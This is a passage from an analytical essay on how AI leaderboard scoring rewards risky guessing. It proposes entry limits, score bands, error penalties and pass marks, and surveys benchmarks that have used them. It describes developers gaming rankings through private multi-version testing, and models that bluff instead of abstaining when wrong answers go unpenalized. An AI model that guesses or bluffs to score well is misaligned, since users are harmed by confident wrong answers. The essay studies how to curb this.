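| First place, with an equally large penalty for last | 200 | 100 |
| Equal prizes for the top seven | 143 | 130 |
| Equal prizes for everyone except last | 111 | 111 |

The average is 100 chips in every row. When seven players receive equal prizes, half of all players finish with at least 130 chips, although about a quarter still finish below 60. When the gambles are unfavorable, flatter prizes also reduce the average loss because players stop gambling sooner.

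The best prizes depend on what the organizer wants. Nutz and Zhang prove that winner-take-all is always best when only the top result matters, as in a competition to design a building. If the organizer cares about the median player among ten, equal prizes for the top seven are best when gambles are fair. Someone looking for a single proof of an open problem is closer to the first case, but people who use chatbots are closer to the second, because they use many different models and are harmed by the bad answers.

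Gilpatric (2009) studied a penalty for finishing last as a way to control risk-taking. In the table, adding this penalty to a winner-take-all contest lowers the highest possible finish from 1,000 chips to 200. The penalty would be difficult to use on an AI leaderboard, because a developer who expected to come last could choose not to enter.

Leaderboard operators don't set the main prizes, such as publicity and investment. Making the prizes more equal across ranks also wouldn't change binary marking, which gives a wrong guess the same score as no answer.

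### Fewer entries, bands and pass marks

Limiting the number of entries reduces the reward for luck. In the earlier example, testing 27 versions in private raised a losing gamble's chance of success from 10% to 94%. With a limit of two versions, the chance would be about 19%. The limit has to cover both private and published tests, or developers will test many versions in private and enter only the best.

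Kaggle's basketball contest already limited each participant to two models, but Landgraf still chose his forecasts to win a prize rather than to be as accurate as possible. A limit makes it harder to benefit from many attempts, but it doesn't change what a developer wants from each one.

A leaderboard could also group models into bands when the test can't tell them apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the 13 entries that Xu and colleagues identified as the leading group would share first place. A lucky half-point would then seldom change a model's position. The edge of a band can still tempt developers, just as a bonus threshold tempts a worker who expects to fall short. The temptation would be weaker if the bands moved with the scores and their margins of error, because developers couldn't know in advance exactly where the edge would fall.

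Pass marks have the same weakness if they apply to accuracy, since a developer whose model is just below the mark would gain from making it guess. A limit on wrong answers works better. Suppose a leaderboard lists only models that answer at most 10% of the questions wrongly. A model that gets 15% wrong can't qualify by guessing more, only by learning more or abstaining more. But if the leaderboard then ranks the qualifying models by accuracy, a model that gets 4% wrong could improve its rank by guessing more, as long as its wrong answers stay within the 10% limit. To prevent this, the organizer would have to put the qualifying models in one group without ranking them, or rank them by a score that penalizes wrong answers.

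### What has been tried, and who would have to go first

AI tests have used some of these ideas, mostly in a weaker form.

| Change | Closest use so far |
|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | AA-Omniscience, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Stating the rules | AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than an error, but not by how much |
| Scoring confidence | Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error but ranks mainly by accuracy |
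| Limiting entries | Kaggle's basketball contest |
| Bands | Xu and colleagues' reanalysis of SWE-bench Verified |
| Lotteries or last-place penalties | No known use on a major AI leaderboard |

Penalties and open rubrics are the easiest to adopt, because whoever runs a test can adopt them alone. If the test already records abstentions separately, adding a penalty only requires recalculating the scores. An open rubric requires running the models again, but Kalai and colleagues spent less than $2,800 on their whole four-model experiment. The bigger problem is that new scores aren't comparable with old ones, and developers who do badly under the new rules can quote a different test. The most prominent leaderboards therefore have a reason to change first, since developers can't easily ignore them.

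Choosing a penalty is also contentious because it can determine which model ranks first. In the four-model experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on ordinary accuracy, but slightly ahead of both with a one-point penalty that was not disclosed to the models. Publishing scores at several penalties would avoid this choice, though readers would probably still look for a single number.

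Claude's results suggest roughly how much accuracy a developer gives up by making its model cautious before the tests change. When the model wasn't told the rules, it abstained on about a third of the questions and got 37% right. When told to guess, it got 46% right, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Grok 4. Most of its initial accuracy gap with those models therefore came from abstaining. Telling the other three models to guess changed their accuracy by about a point at most.

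A developer that runs its own tests can avoid this loss by adding the instruction to guess. It can't do that on a leaderboard with a fixed prompt, but the organizer could add the same instruction for everyone. The leaderboard would still measure accuracy, there would be no argument over the size of a penalty for wrong answers, and a model that is cautious with its users would no longer rank lower for it. But a model that bluffs to everyone would score just as well, so rewarding caution would still require a penalty.
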